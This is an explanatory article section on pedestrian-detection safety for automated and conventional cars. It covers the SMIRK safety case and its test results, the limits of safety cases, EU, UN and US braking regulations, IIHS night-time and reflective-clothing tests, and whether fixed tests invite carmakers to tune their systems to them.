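A coverage list can also make a detector seem better tested than it is. JAAD includes snowy videos, and the detector's log-average miss rate (LAMR) for small, unobstructed people was lower in them (39.3%) than overall. But the snow in those videos is lying on the ground, so the result doesn't show how the detector performs in falling snow.

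### SMIRK's results and its missing road workers

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake for empty rural roads in clear daylight, has a complete, public safety case. It follows AMLAS, University of York guidance that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence in six stages and grew out of the same research as the crossing paper. When radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects anything too unlike the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes.

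A separate team tested the system on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as checked | 0.13% | 2.3% |

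The detector meets the limit on false positives only with the monitor, but the monitor multiplies misses within 50 metres by about 18. The test images show three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for 92% of the increase, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The monitor was trained on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably rejected the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. The paper's log of erroneous behaviour covers children and partly hidden people but not the road worker.

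The last row of the table has another problem. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The complete system fails this requirement with a result of 2.3%, which is described as satisfactory in the results section against a limit of 3%.

The limits are also loose. A 7% miss rate within 50 metres is 700 times the 1 in 10,000 discussed in the previous section. The 93% figure for correct detections comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The developers then checked that figure in simulation, but nobody derived it from an acceptable number of injuries.

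In whole-system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 further scenarios. Four of the pedestrian scenarios included the road worker, but none showed the weakness found in the image tests. Even if we treat the 25 scenarios as random trials, braking at the first opportunity in all of them is compatible with a failure rate above 10%.

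The developers acknowledge other limits. SMIRK has driven only in a simulator, where objects appear only if someone scripts them, and all its simulated people share one radar signature. The developers state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

### Can a safety case be complete and still wrong?

Critics can point to a serious gap in the evidence for SMIRK, even though its safety case includes all 34 documents and independent engineers concluded that the system met every requirement. The data requirements assume that eight simulated figures represent the pedestrians the system will encounter, and no test in the project could have shown that assumption to be false.

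The wording of data requirements makes such gaps easy to overlook. Gauerhof and colleagues require a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, weather and distances, which leaves someone else to decide what is sufficient. SMIRK's developers replaced "sufficient" with stricter wording such as "all types of pedestrians". They could meet that requirement because their simulator contains so few types, but nobody could meet it on a city street.

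A simplifying assumption that is harmless in a research paper can kill someone if it is carried over into a vehicle. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, to keep their example manageable. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe also had no provision for people crossing elsewhere.

*Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, suggests restricting a detector's use, for example to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. This makes the safety claim more accurate, but a restriction can protect people only if the car can keep to it. A car can stay parked when it snows, but it can't avoid encountering a child who is 60% hidden by a parked van, so the planner has to slow down for the people whom the detector's safety case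 leaves out.

Defenders of safety cases reply that writing assumptions down lets others test them. Gauerhof and colleagues found gaps in the JAAD dataset by comparing it with an explicit list, and a log-average miss rate alone would not have revealed that the dataset contains no fog. SMIRK's problems are visible because its developers published the requirements and results. The reply is convincing for safety cases whose evidence is public, but developers of driverless taxis have published descriptions of their safety cases without the full evidence, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

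UL 4600 also requires monitoring in service. Suppose a safety case rests on the assumption that at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within braking distance is wearing high-visibility clothing. The company can check that figure every week against fleet recordings, and a result of 5 in 1,000 would show that part of the safety argument no longer holds. The check works only if the company has written the assumption down and agreed in advance what it will do if the assumption fails.

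A complete safety case is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has tested its assumptions about the data. Abandoning safety cases would not help, because developers would still make the same assumptions without stating them.

### European and United Nations rules for automated driving

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also relies mainly on a safety argument. The manufacturer describes the ODD and its hazards, and the approval authority audits the company's safety management, examines its evidence and carries out tests. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-relevant incidents.

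The regulation suggests one overall figure, an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. No manufacturer can produce such evidence before its first approval, so showing compliance even with a numerical limit depends on an argument from simulations, tests and the design of the system.

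United Nations rules are more specific about narrower systems. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Even so, it requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, which can be checked on a test track. For automated driving in general, a UN working party approved draft rules in January 2026 and sent them to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote in June. The draft takes a broader approach, with a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests and monitoring in service.

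The United States has no federal performance test for automated driving. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess it, and expects to develop tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable.

### The American braking rule and its moving deadline

For ordinary cars, the United States has adopted a much more demanding test. In 2021, Congress required a rule on automatic emergency braking, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and the agency issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

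The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness. In the dark, with only its headlights on the road, the car has to avoid an adult dummy. At test speeds up to 60 km/h the dummy crosses the road, and at speeds up to 65 km/h it walks along the road ahead. Any contact is a failure. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars only in daylight, so no test combines a hidden child with a dark street.

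Carmakers objected soon after the rule appeared. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-child scenario and made smaller changes, but rejected the other requests. The industry's main trade group then asked a court to overturn the rule. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that the group considers avoiding a vehicle ahead at 62 mph unrealistic. The case has been on hold since February 2025. The same article reports that NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer safety ratings until the 2027 model year.

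On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 vehicle models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after publication. In the notice, as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency says its main concern is that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

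In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially confusing because the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also use automatic braking. Driverless cars often have lidar and more computing power than ordinary cars, so the two policies don't strictly conflict. But the delay would postpone the rule's benefits, which NHTSA estimated at a minimum of 360 lives saved a year, according to the National Law Review.

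Almost every new car already has emergency braking, but in the preliminary results it struggled in some conditions, including darkness. Darkness also reduced detectors' scores in the BDD100K studies. These tests measure the whole car, so brakes and false-alarm settings may explain some of the failures, especially at high speed.

### Darkness and reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has studied how production systems perform in the dark, on a track and in real crashes. Its 2022 analysis of nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer such crashes than cars without it. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads at dawn, at dusk or in the dark. On unlit roads in the dark, there was no difference.

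Later that year, the institute introduced a night-time track test. An adult dummy either crosses the road in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph, or represents a pedestrian walking along the edge of the lane as the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph. The institute runs each scenario with both low and high beams. Only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half received the lowest rating or no credit. Most had done well in the daytime version. These results are dated, since the vehicles were models from around 2022, but NHTSA's tests of 2025 models suggest that the difficulty persists.

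In January 2025, the IIHS published a test of whether a pedestrian's clothing affects automatic braking. Researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, towards a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph in the dark, with different levels of road lighting. The dummy's outfits included plain black clothes, a reflective jacket, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. When the dummy wore reflective strips, the Honda did not slow down in any run.

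Reflective strips help human drivers see people at night, and road workers wear them because they work close to moving traffic, so failing to detect people who wear them is dangerous. The experiment doesn't show why the Honda failed. Its training data may have contained too few people in reflective clothing, or the bright strips may have hidden the outline of the body in the camera image. The Subaru's result shows that a production system can handle such clothing. The test covered only three models, so its percentages can't be taken as typical of all cars.

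### Does a fixed test become another benchmark?

Safety ratings and laws must treat every manufacturer alike, so carmakers know the test dummy, speeds and scenarios in advance. They can collect training images of that dummy and adjust the braking threshold until the car passes. This may improve the test score more than performance on other streets, as may also happen when researchers tune a detector to the CityPersons benchmark.

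The clothing test's results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. To show that carmakers tune their systems to the test, researchers would have to compare the standard dummy with unfamiliar dummies of the same size and clothing contrast. If cars braked reliably only for the standard one, tuning would be the likely explanation.

Fixed tests still have an advantage over an image benchmark, because they measure whether the whole car stops in time and do not penalise a loosely drawn bounding box. They also give carmakers a reason to fix known weaknesses. After the IIHS made night-time performance a condition of its highest award, a carmaker could no longer win it with a system that worked only by day. If a test covered a wide enough range of conditions, tuning a car to pass it would be hard to distinguish from improving the car.

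The pedestrian scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, include a child running out from behind parked cars and adults crossing at night. Carmakers submit predicted results for a grid of speeds and scenarios, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection on the track. Its 2026 protocols also vary the conditions around the standard scenarios to test robustness. By contrast, the pedestrian braking test that the UN prescribes and the EU applies to new cars takes place only in daylight.

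Regulators could extend random selection to clothing and light without giving up repeatability. For example, they could publish five outfits, four light levels and six speeds, which make 120 combinations, and draw 12 for each car. A car that fails in 12 of the 120 would have about a 74% chance of being tested on at least one of those 12. Carmakers would know every possible test in advance, but would have to prepare for all 120.
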